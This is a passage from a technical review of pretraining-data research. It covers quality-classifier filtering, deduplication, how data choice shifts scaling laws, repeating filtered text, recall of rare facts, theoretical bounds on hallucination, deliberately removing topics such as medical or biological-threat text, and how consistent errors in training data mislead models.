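| DCLM-Baseline plus code and maths, 7B | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, undisclosed mix | 15 trillion | 57.6 | 66.2 |

Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so Falcon had learned little that this test measures. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored ten points higher with about a quarter of the tokens, but it did slightly worse than Falcon on the broader CORE tasks. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline did better on both tests. The largest DCLM model came close to Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much computation. Falcon and Llama 3 differ from the other models in more than their data, so the cleanest comparison is between the two models trained on 0.28 trillion tokens.

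Leaked test questions don't explain the gain, though a classifier that picks out questions and answers might pick those out too. When the team deleted passages that matched MMLU questions and trained again, the score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. Results like these made classifier filtering standard, and newer work still supports it. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models of several sizes, trained on 172 billion filtered tokens, did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample of the same web datasets.

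DCLM-Baseline was good enough that adding Wikipedia, books, academic papers and code in the usual proportions lowered its CORE score from 31.1 to 29.9. The same additions raised the score of C4, an older and less strictly filtered web corpus, by 2.2 points.

### Higher scores without better predictions

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) showed in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a classifier works only partly by finding web pages that resemble the good examples. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with varying strictness, using several sets of good examples. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on a test of school science questions generally rose, but the loss on the good examples themselves usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples worse than a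 model trained on unfiltered web text did.

The explanation lies in what the classifier calculates. An ideal one gives page x the score:

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good examples and on the web. A page scores well if it is common among the good examples and rare on the web. Suppose casual advice makes up 10% of the good examples and 5% of web pages, while worked science explanations make up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of web pages. The science explanations are 20 times as common among the good examples as on the web, and the advice is only twice as common. A strict filter keeps the science and drops the advice, even though the good examples contain five times as much advice as science.

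So the classifier filters the good examples too. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one set of good examples into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering lowered the model's loss on the top groups and sharply raised it on the bottom ones. The top groups were closest to the test questions, which explains why accuracy improved. In another experiment, the team built a "good" dataset large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the top 1% of web text, selected by a classifier trained on that dataset, reached 53.8%.

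The team also proposed a stricter test of quality: training on cleaner text should make a model better even at predicting dirtier text. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the words in some documents, but it didn't hold when they used classifier scores to judge which text was cleaner. The scores therefore seem to measure closeness to a particular style or subject, and the gains depend on the tests rewarding that style. The choice of examples that define good text also affects whose writing remains in the corpus.

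### Rankings that change with scale

Small experiments can help predict which filtered dataset will work best in a full training run. DataComp-LM compared ten ways of preparing data, using both 7-billion-parameter models and smaller ones. The correlation with the 7-billion-parameter models' scores was 0.84 for models with 412 million parameters and 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion.

Ardalani and colleagues looked at a wider range of conditions and found that rankings often reverse. They built QualityPajama, a suite of 23 datasets made from the English part of 34 crawls. Fourteen came from filtering, and a language model rewrote text for the other nine. The filters removed near copies, offensive pages, and pages with placeholder text, stray code, certain PageRank scores or sentences of certain lengths. The team trained more than 100 models on each dataset, over 2,000 in all. The filtering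 experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters and up to 40 billion tokens of text, with no repetition. They measured loss on held-out crawl text and 16 other kinds of English writing, such as court opinions, medical papers and film subtitles.

The team fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each dataset. A higher coefficient (A or B) means more loss at a given size, and a higher exponent (α or β) means that this loss shrinks faster as the model or the dataset grows. Earlier research had found that changes to a model's design mostly affect the coefficients. Changes to the data affected both coefficients and exponents, and a higher coefficient tended to come with a higher exponent. A dataset that gives higher loss than another in small training runs can therefore give lower loss in larger ones.

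For example, the published constants for the starting text are B = 1,537 and β = 0.23. Removing offensive pages and pages with placeholder text or stray code lowers B to 442 and β to 0.17. For a very large model, these constants imply that training on the cleaned text gives roughly 14% lower loss at 100 million tokens, but roughly 13% higher loss at 10 billion. The models never saw a document twice, so running out of text can't explain this reversal. The removed pages may have contained patterns that only help once a model has learned the basics.

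The choice of data also changes the best way to divide training compute between model size and number of tokens. At the compute used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, the fitted formulas predict that the best number of parameters differs between filters by a factor of up to 14, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of up to 182. A rule such as 20 tokens per parameter may therefore fail for a corpus unlike the one it was derived from.

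DataComp-LM's stable rankings are consistent with this. It trained its models on 20 tokens per parameter, and the largest run in that comparison used about 300 times as much computation as the smallest. The rankings could still change over a wider range of computation or at a different ratio of tokens to parameters.

### How much deduplication saves

In QualityPajama, removing exact copies left 83% of the text, yet Ardalani and colleagues calculate that it cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. Removing all pages with a similarity above 0.7 is supposed to cut it by a factor of 300.

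The exact savings are not very reliable, partly because they are extrapolated. The largest possible filtering run took about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 20,000 times that and the published curves extend to 10^35 FLOPs. The figures are also somewhat inconsistent, because the team reports that the 0.7 threshold saves ten times as much as exact deduplication, which would make the total 1,000 rather than 300.

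The fits are also fragile. E, the loss that no amount of training removes, should be well above zero, but it came out close to zero for 59% of the combinations of training and test text. One published fit for exact deduplication has E = 0.05, against 0.50 for the text before deduplication. When E is almost zero, the fitted curve keeps falling much further, which makes the projected savings look enormous. Adding a penalty that kept E near a plausible value reduced the share of combinations with this problem to 3.3%, and the differences between datasets remained. The evidence that deduplication changes the scaling law is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a 100-fold or 300-fold saving.

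Text can also be redundant without being copied. Ten thousand pages explaining how to reset a phone may share few exact phrases and still teach a model little more than the first hundred. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups documents by similarity and measures this redundancy as density, the number of documents in a group divided by the volume the group occupies. Across more than 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters, those trained on dense data improved more slowly as the amount of text grew, and the usual scaling formula overestimated their performance.

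Chen and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to density and partly to training on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, so their results don't show how much better data alone would help. Removing similar text doesn't always improve a model either. When the DataComp-LM team removed pages with similar meanings, the CORE score fell from 27.5 to 27.1.

### Repeating the best text or adding worse text

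Filtering can force a developer to repeat data. A developer who wants to train on 1 trillion tokens but keeps only the best 100 billion must either use them ten times or add worse pages that the model hasn't seen before.

In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this choice at ByteDance. They removed near copies from 15 trillion English tokens of Common Crawl, leaving 3.7 trillion, and sorted the pages into six groups by classifier score. Then they trained models on different mixes of the groups. In one comparison, two models with 850 million parameters saw the best 5% of pages about 16 times and about 10 times. They did equally well early in training, but the model that saw those pages 16 times improved more slowly later and finished with a higher loss.

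To predict the best mix, the team estimated how much information a model collects from each group and added the amounts up:

information = Σ f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

For each group, f is the information per token, M is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of times the model trains on them. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ rises with model size. A larger λ means the model learns more from each pass, so it gains less from repeats. In the fitted version, each group has about 40% as much information per token as the group above it.

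The team fitted the formula to 27 runs with at most 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted the loss of new mixes and larger models, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. These are some of the mixes it recommends when the source holds 500 billion tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | From the best 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Times the best 5% repeats |
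|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | Under 1% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

Larger models and longer runs need more variety, but every recipe here uses almost none of the bottom 60% of pages. The team tested one recipe by training a 2.5-billion-parameter model on it, and it beat the standard mixes. The other recipes are predictions. On 25 new mixes for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.76, which is good enough to pick out promising mixes but not to rank similar ones.

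Experiments with German text also favour a small, clean corpus. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a strictly filtered corpus beat one pass over a larger, less filtered one at every model size and training budget tested. This is useful evidence for languages with less text than English, where strict filtering might seem to leave too little to train on.

### Training on the unfiltered crawl

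Mohri and colleagues asked what happens if computation is not a constraint. They trained models of several sizes on the 670-million-token sample and on its five filtered versions, making as many passes through the data as helped and tuning weight decay to limit overfitting. They compared the lowest loss they could reach by training on each dataset.

A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, and more training didn't look likely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version, once they had trained long enough. The best result, a loss of 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on everything, including pages in languages other than English. The test text was clean English from a filtered web corpus, FineWeb-Edu,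 and a collection of model-written articles. So training on the raw crawl made the model better at predicting text quite unlike most of the crawl.

The comparison may be unfair to the strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, which keeps only about 14 million tokens of the sample. A model with a billion parameters will quickly memorise those, so the team tried again with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. Even deliberately added nonsense did little lasting harm to the larger models.

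Another objection is that loss may be the wrong measure, since Nait Saada and colleagues showed that classifier filtering can improve test scores without improving loss. Mohri and colleagues also ran three tests of everyday reasoning and school science. The results followed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier, so the case against filtering is stronger for loss than for test scores.

The team offers a simple mathematical model of why size matters. It is a linear model that must learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some not, and can represent only r patterns. Its lowest possible error is:

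error = noise + (σ² of every pattern after the r strongest)

σ is the strength of a pattern. If r is small, junk patterns compete with useful ones for space. Once r is at least as large as the number of patterns, the second part is zero and the junk costs nothing. A real language model is far more complicated, but the experiments show the same change between small and large models.

### How far away the crossover is

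The larger the sample of text, the more passes a model needed over it before the unfiltered version outperformed RefinedWeb. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a 670-million-token sample, about three over a 2-billion-token sample, and about ten over a 10-billion-token sample. Larger models needed fewer passes, while with 80 million parameters, the unfiltered version never outperformed RefinedWeb on the 10-billion-token sample.

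Mohri and colleagues fitted these crossing points and extended the trend to all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool. They assumed 600 training tokens per parameter in one version and four passes over the pool in another, and got a crossover near 10^30 FLOPs both times. That is about 2,000 times the computation of the largest pretraining runs, which they cite as about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10^29 FLOPs by 2030, a tenth of what the crossover requires.

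By the usual estimate, such a run would take 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Four passes over the pool come to 960 trillion tokens, which would leave enough computation for a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters, still about ten times the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, and would train on the pool about 42 times.

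This is also a very long extrapolation, since the full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. It concerns only RefinedWeb, which is filtered with rules and no quality classifier. Nobody has projected when the raw crawl would overtake DCLM-Baseline.

### When filtering pays

Whether computation or text is in short supply explains most of these results. If a developer has only enough computation to train on a small part of the available text, as in the DataComp-LM experiments, each bad page takes the place of a good one, so strict filtering helps. If the developer has enough computation to train on all the text several times, removing a page just means repeating another one, and at some point even a mediocre new page is more useful than another repetition.

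*InfoLaw*'s recommendations fall between these extremes. Its longest runs amount to two passes over the source, far fewer than the ten that a billion-parameter model needed on Mohri's largest sample. It also evaluates models on test questions rather than loss on general text, which favours pages that resemble tests. The German experiments also stopped well short of unlimited computation.

Today's largest open training runs are already near the size at which the strictest filters cause repetition. DCLM-Baseline holds 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run of 20 trillion tokens, like Nemotron 3 Ultra's, would need more than five passes over it. Applying the looser RefinedWeb rules to DCLM-Pool would leave about 31 trillion tokens, including duplicates. A developer with that much computation has good reason to loosen the filter a little, but not yet to abandon it.

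Deduplication differs from filtering because removing an exact copy loses almost no information, so it should remain worthwhile even when text is scarce. Mohri's results are not evidence against this, because a small random sample of the web contains few of the many copies in the full crawl.

Mohri and colleagues also did not test giving good pages more weight while keeping the rest; they either kept a page or deleted it. They tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and did no fine-tuning afterwards. Many of the largest current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the team warns that these may be less stable and need more carefully chosen text. Their crawl data was collected before 2023, when the web held far fewer pages written by language models, and they say it is unclear whether such pages would do harm.

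## What does a model learn about things its training text rarely mentions?

How often a fact appears in a corpus strongly affects whether a model can state it later, and filtering and deduplication change that frequency. A few people, places and events appear on millions of pages, while a far larger number, called the long tail, appear in only one or a handful of documents. Models are much less reliable about the long tail, even when the right answer was in their training text.

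### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that could have taught a model the answers to trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They had to run name-recognition software over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks. The counts are rough, because when the team read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

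Every model tested was more accurate on questions that had more relevant documents in its training data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

Questions about obscure subjects don't seem to be inherently harder. When people answered a similar set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, they did best on those with the fewest relevant training documents. The comparison is imperfect because the people were reading while the models were working from memory.

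Retraining gave stronger evidence. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the web corpus described earlier. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few relevant documents, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by the same proportion, so some of the drop may come from less training.

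Adding another general source of text would probably not help much. When questions were ranked by how many relevant documents each of five corpora contained, the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others. Accuracy on questions about rare facts improved with model size, but slowly. Extrapolating from this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that good accuracy might take a quadrillion parameters, and they considered letting the model look up documents a more promising remedy.

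### How much a model can store

Each time a fact appears in the training text, training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to encode it. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a rare fact gets few of these updates, and that updates from more common text can overwrite them. Rare facts also compete with everything else in the corpus for a limited number of parameters.

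Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model's parameters can hold. They invented people with random biographies, trained models only on those biographies, and calculated how many bits the models had stored. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possible values, so storing it takes log2(67,200), or about 16, bits. A birth city, university, degree subject and employer add about 31 bits, for a total of 47 per person.

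Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At the higher rate, a model with a billion parameters could store the facts about roughly 40 million of these people, allowing a few bits each for their names. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at two bits of knowledge per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. But a real corpus is mostly other text. When they mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk, the models' capacity for the biographies fell by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times.

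Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A web address such as wikipedia.org can serve as this marker, because the model can learn to associate the address with text worth storing. Mohri and colleagues found that junk eventually did little harm to large models, but their models had many parameters for a small sample of text, so junk competed much less with useful text for capacity.

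### Facts that appear all at once

Because a model has limited capacity, the amount it learns about a subject can jump suddenly as that subject's share of the training text grows. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied their share of the training tokens. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the facts in 1.28 million biographies when the biographies made up 30% of the mix, but 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Increasing the model's size while keeping the share fixed produced a similar jump.

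Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mix with 20% biographies, still had near-zero accuracy after it had seen each person about 3,000 times. An exposure count such as Allen-Zhu and Li's 1,000 is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will learn a fact, because the rest of the corpus also matters.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a container of limited size. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the training text, and each fact makes up a share p of the biographies. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the overall loss by about r × p. Using the same space for patterns in web text lowers it by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. Storing the fact pays off only when:

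r × p > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

When r is small, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's capacity and α is a constant from the scaling law for web text. The team's fitted α predicted an exponent α+1 of 1.28, and a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency gave 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

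Deleting some facts from the training data can increase the number a model learns. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of biographies, even when they made up 30% of its training data. Keeping a random 56% of the people, and repeating them more often to fill the same share, raised accuracy over the full set to 40%. With 62.5% of the people kept, each appeared too rarely and accuracy was nearly zero. Adding short summaries of real Wikipedia biographies, with just a name, birth date and occupation, also raised the number of facts learned, by up to 20-fold.

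These jumps are so sharp because every invented person appeared equally often. Facts in Wikipedia vary widely in frequency, so a model would cross their thresholds at different sizes, and its average accuracy should rise smoothly. The team found the predicted pattern in released Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often facts appear. In practice, a trial on a small model could make a small specialised source look worthless when a larger model would learn most of it.

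### Predicting recall from model size and topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for a formula that combines model size with how common a topic is. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which produced 8,913 references. Software compared each one with library databases, and a language model judged whether it fitted the topic. The two scores multiplied together gave a quality score between 0 and 1. The team fitted this formula to 3,661 references from 16 dense models:

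quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid. Quality stays near 0 when z is very low, rises fastest around 0.5, and levels off near 1. Some predictions from the fitted constants are:

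| Parameters | Topic with 100 works | Topic with 10,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

A tenfold increase in model size raises z by 1.48, and a tenfold increase in works on the topic raises it by 0.46. By this formula, making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

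DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the school dropout topic. Their published constants instead give about 33 trillion, which is still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

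When the smallest models lacked references, they filled the gaps with repeated titles and names. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model listed a first author called Smith for each of the 24 topics. Larger models recalled less famous work. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

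The formula explains about 60% of the variation in quality, with 42% from model size and a further 18% from topic frequency. Models of the same size still differed by up to 0.23, presumably because they were trained differently. Smith co-founded the company that makes the checking software, but the team left out his ratings when it checked the software's accuracy.

A more serious weakness is how the study measures frequency. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training corpora, so S counts papers in an index and may be a poor guide to how often the models saw a topic. S also doesn't distinguish between a thousand papers that repeat the same famous studies and a thousand that each report a separate one, although only repetition makes a particular reference easier to learn. The results fit the idea that frequency helps recall, but the constants might be quite different with true counts,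 or with facts other than references.

### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the fact stored in its parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model hasn't stored from facts that it has stored but can't produce when asked. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

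To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. A fact counted as encoded if the model got it right more than half the time on either task. For a fact to count as known, the model had to pass four questions about it without the article text, such as two about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

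GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning (text a model produces to work through a question before answering), they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Extended reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5% to 20% of those that weren't encoded. This suggests that it mostly helps a model find what it has already stored.

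Gemini 3 Pro encoded most rare facts but often failed to recall them directly. It encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Smaller models encoded fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that weren't encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

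The definitions make the gap between encoded and known facts look larger. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, given about 100 words of helpful context, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 93% chance of passing each question, only 75% of the facts would count as known. The definitions can't explain the whole pattern, though, because popular and rare facts were tested with the same four questions and still differed by 21 points.

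More seriously, Wikipedia may not represent the long tail at all. It is a small part of most corpora, but developers favour it, other sites copy it, and other pages often cover the same subjects. Even its least visited pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an article, while most local history, minor research and company records have no article. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend beyond Wikipedia.

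Li (not Allen-Zhu's co-author) tested models on more obscure facts, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. Some of the hardest require naming the field and one real work or affiliation of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't do this reliably. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li concludes that better training methods can't compress arbitrary facts, so storing more of them takes more parameters.

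The 91% figure is probably too high, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which removes some of the evidence against a link with size. The test also measures only recall, so models may have stored information about some of the obscure researchers that they failed to recall. The leading models probably store nearly everything on Wikipedia but often fail to retrieve it, and they probably don't store many rarer facts at all. Nobody has yet run Calderon's storage test on facts that appear in only a few documents.

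### Facts that appear only once

Some errors would occur even with unlimited capacity, because the text doesn't contain the answers. The number of facts that appear exactly once can be used to estimate how many are missing altogether. Suppose a corpus consists of N statements drawn independently, and a particular fact makes up a share p of all such statements in the world. The corpus misses that fact with probability (1 − p)^N. Adding up over all facts gives the expected share of new statements that will be about something the corpus never mentioned:

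missing share = Σ p(1 − p)^N

A fact appears exactly once with probability N × p(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding these up gives the expected number of facts seen once, called singletons, and dividing by N gives:

singletons / N = Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

The two sums are almost equal because they differ by a single draw. The share of statements that appear only once is therefore a good estimate of the missing share. This is the Good-Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953.

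If a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 200 about people who appear only once and 800 about 100 famous people, its singleton rate (the share of statements about people who appear once) is 20%. About 20% of birthday statements in new text should be about people the corpus never mentioned. A model that imitates the text will also give birthdays for unfamiliar people about 20% of the time, and each guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

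Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this argument into a lower limit on errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability a model gives to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the text. The third term allows for chance in small samples. For 1,000 statements it is about 2.4, so the formula gives no useful minimum error rate in the example above. For 100 million statements with the same 20% rate, the term falls to 0.015, and a well-calibrated model must be wrong at least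 18% of the time.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so no pattern in the text reveals the answer. Birthdays fit this, but sums don't.
- The training statements are independent and contain no errors. Errors would probably make the model worse.
- Users ask about each fact in the same proportions as the training text.
- The model is well calibrated. Pretraining pushes a model towards this, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

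The last assumption often fails after fine-tuning, which can teach a model to say "I don't know", so the limit doesn't apply to every chatbot. But developers have a reason to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

The limit also doesn't cover facts that a corpus repeats. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published papers appear in many places, such as citations, indexes and their authors' websites, so facts that appear only once can't explain why models invent references. They suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models invent fewer references.

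Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experimental test of the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on lists of facts about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. It stayed below 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the limit.

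Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. For one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about familiar people, so it wrote about unfamiliar ones less often. For two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns present these results as a reason not to remove every duplicate, but a model trained this way may also include the repeated facts where they don't belong.

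Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found a simpler condition for these errors. They showed that a model that makes statements absent from its training text will almost certainly make some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More text alone can't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Their proof still assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

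That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but poor for science, where existing results make some untested ideas more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. If each new idea a model proposes has a 20% chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one discovery for every four errors. The team trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then tested them on results published after the models' training data ended. Training sets with more singletons (facts that appear only once) led to more correct proposals in both fields. A corpus with many singletons can therefore lead a model to produce new claims, and how many of them are true depends on how well existing results in the subject indicate which ideas are plausible.

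### Removing a subject on purpose

Rare facts can disappear from a corpus by accident, for example when developers train successive models on earlier models' output. Removing such facts deliberately gives clearer evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can compare models that differ mainly in whether they were trained on the removed text.

Removing documents about a single fact usually keeps a model from learning it, but not always. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that models were more likely to learn a fact when researchers added documents about it, and less likely when they removed them. However, some models failed to learn a fact after the researchers added documents, and others learned it after the researchers removed the documents they could find.

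A model can apparently piece some facts together from separate sentences. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers continued training an English model on Persian text and tested it on facts that it couldn't carry over from English. When they removed only the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, the model still scored 30.1%. When they removed every sentence that mentioned the person, the score fell to 24.4%, almost the same as the original English model's 24.1%. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference, so the fall didn't come from having less text. Kandpal's retraining experiment had no such control.

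Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used classifiers to find medical text in an educational web corpus and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters without it. The largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities, even though biology overlaps with medicine. In written answers to health questions, models trained with the strictest filtering were correct about a tenth as often as a model trained on the full corpus.

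Removing medical text more thoroughly made Rathi and Radford's models much worse at predicting it. When they deleted whole documents that the classifier judged to be medical, medical sentences remained in documents about other things, and an unfiltered model could match the filtered model's loss on medical text with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual medical tokens wherever these appeared, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation. A model can learn a lot from scattered fragments. GPT-2, an earlier example, picked up some basic French from short phrases in documents that were otherwise in English.

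The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened as the models grew, so a larger model didn't make up for the missing text. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) targeted such knowledge more directly by removing text related to biological threats. A list of terms cleared about 92% of documents, and classifiers examined the rest. According to Rathi and Radford, the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter model was ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

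## How much harm do errors in the training data do?

The harm from errors depends more on whether they are consistent with one another than on how many there are. Random noise, such as garbled words or mistyped dates, doesn't push a model toward any particular wrong answer. Low-quality but accurate text, such as a rambling forum post or a page of serial numbers, teaches the model little but doesn't mislead it. The same false statement repeated across many documents does the most harm, because a model learns it the same way it learns a fact.

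### Why it matters whether errors agree

Suppose 100 web pages give the year of a battle and only 40 have it right. If the other 60 are spread evenly over 30 different years, each wrong year appears on only 2% of the pages, and a model that has learned these proportions will still rank the right year first. If all 60 copied the same mistaken source, the model would rank the wrong year first, at 60% to 40%. Scattered errors still do some harm because they lower the probability the model gives the right year, so software that picks answers at random according to their probabilities will often pick a wrong one.

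Mohri and colleagues, who ran the experiments on unfiltered web text described above, offer a simple formula for this. They treat a large, well-trained model's answer as a vote among the training examples, in which an example counts for more if it resembles the question:

P(answer) = (total similarity of examples giving that answer) / (total similarity of all examples)

A page of gibberish has almost no similarity to a question about France, so it barely affects the model's answer. But a page saying "The capital of France is Copenhagen" is as similar to the question as a page that names Paris, so it affects the answer just as much. Mohri and colleagues expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if enough pages contain this error.

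Small experiments support this. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) tested four models on 1,000 facts for which their fine-tuning data contained two conflicting answers. GPT-2 gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models were just as evenly split. Models fine-tuned without the conflicts gave one answer a probability of 0.60 to 0.66.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested true answers against random errors and against errors that followed a consistent false rule. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0% on a measure of preference for the truth, while models with 3.5 million to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. With the main false rules, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. A preference for the truth did appear with one false rule of a different design, so it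 isn't clear which kinds of consistent error a model will resist.

### What random noise costs

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of data quality to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

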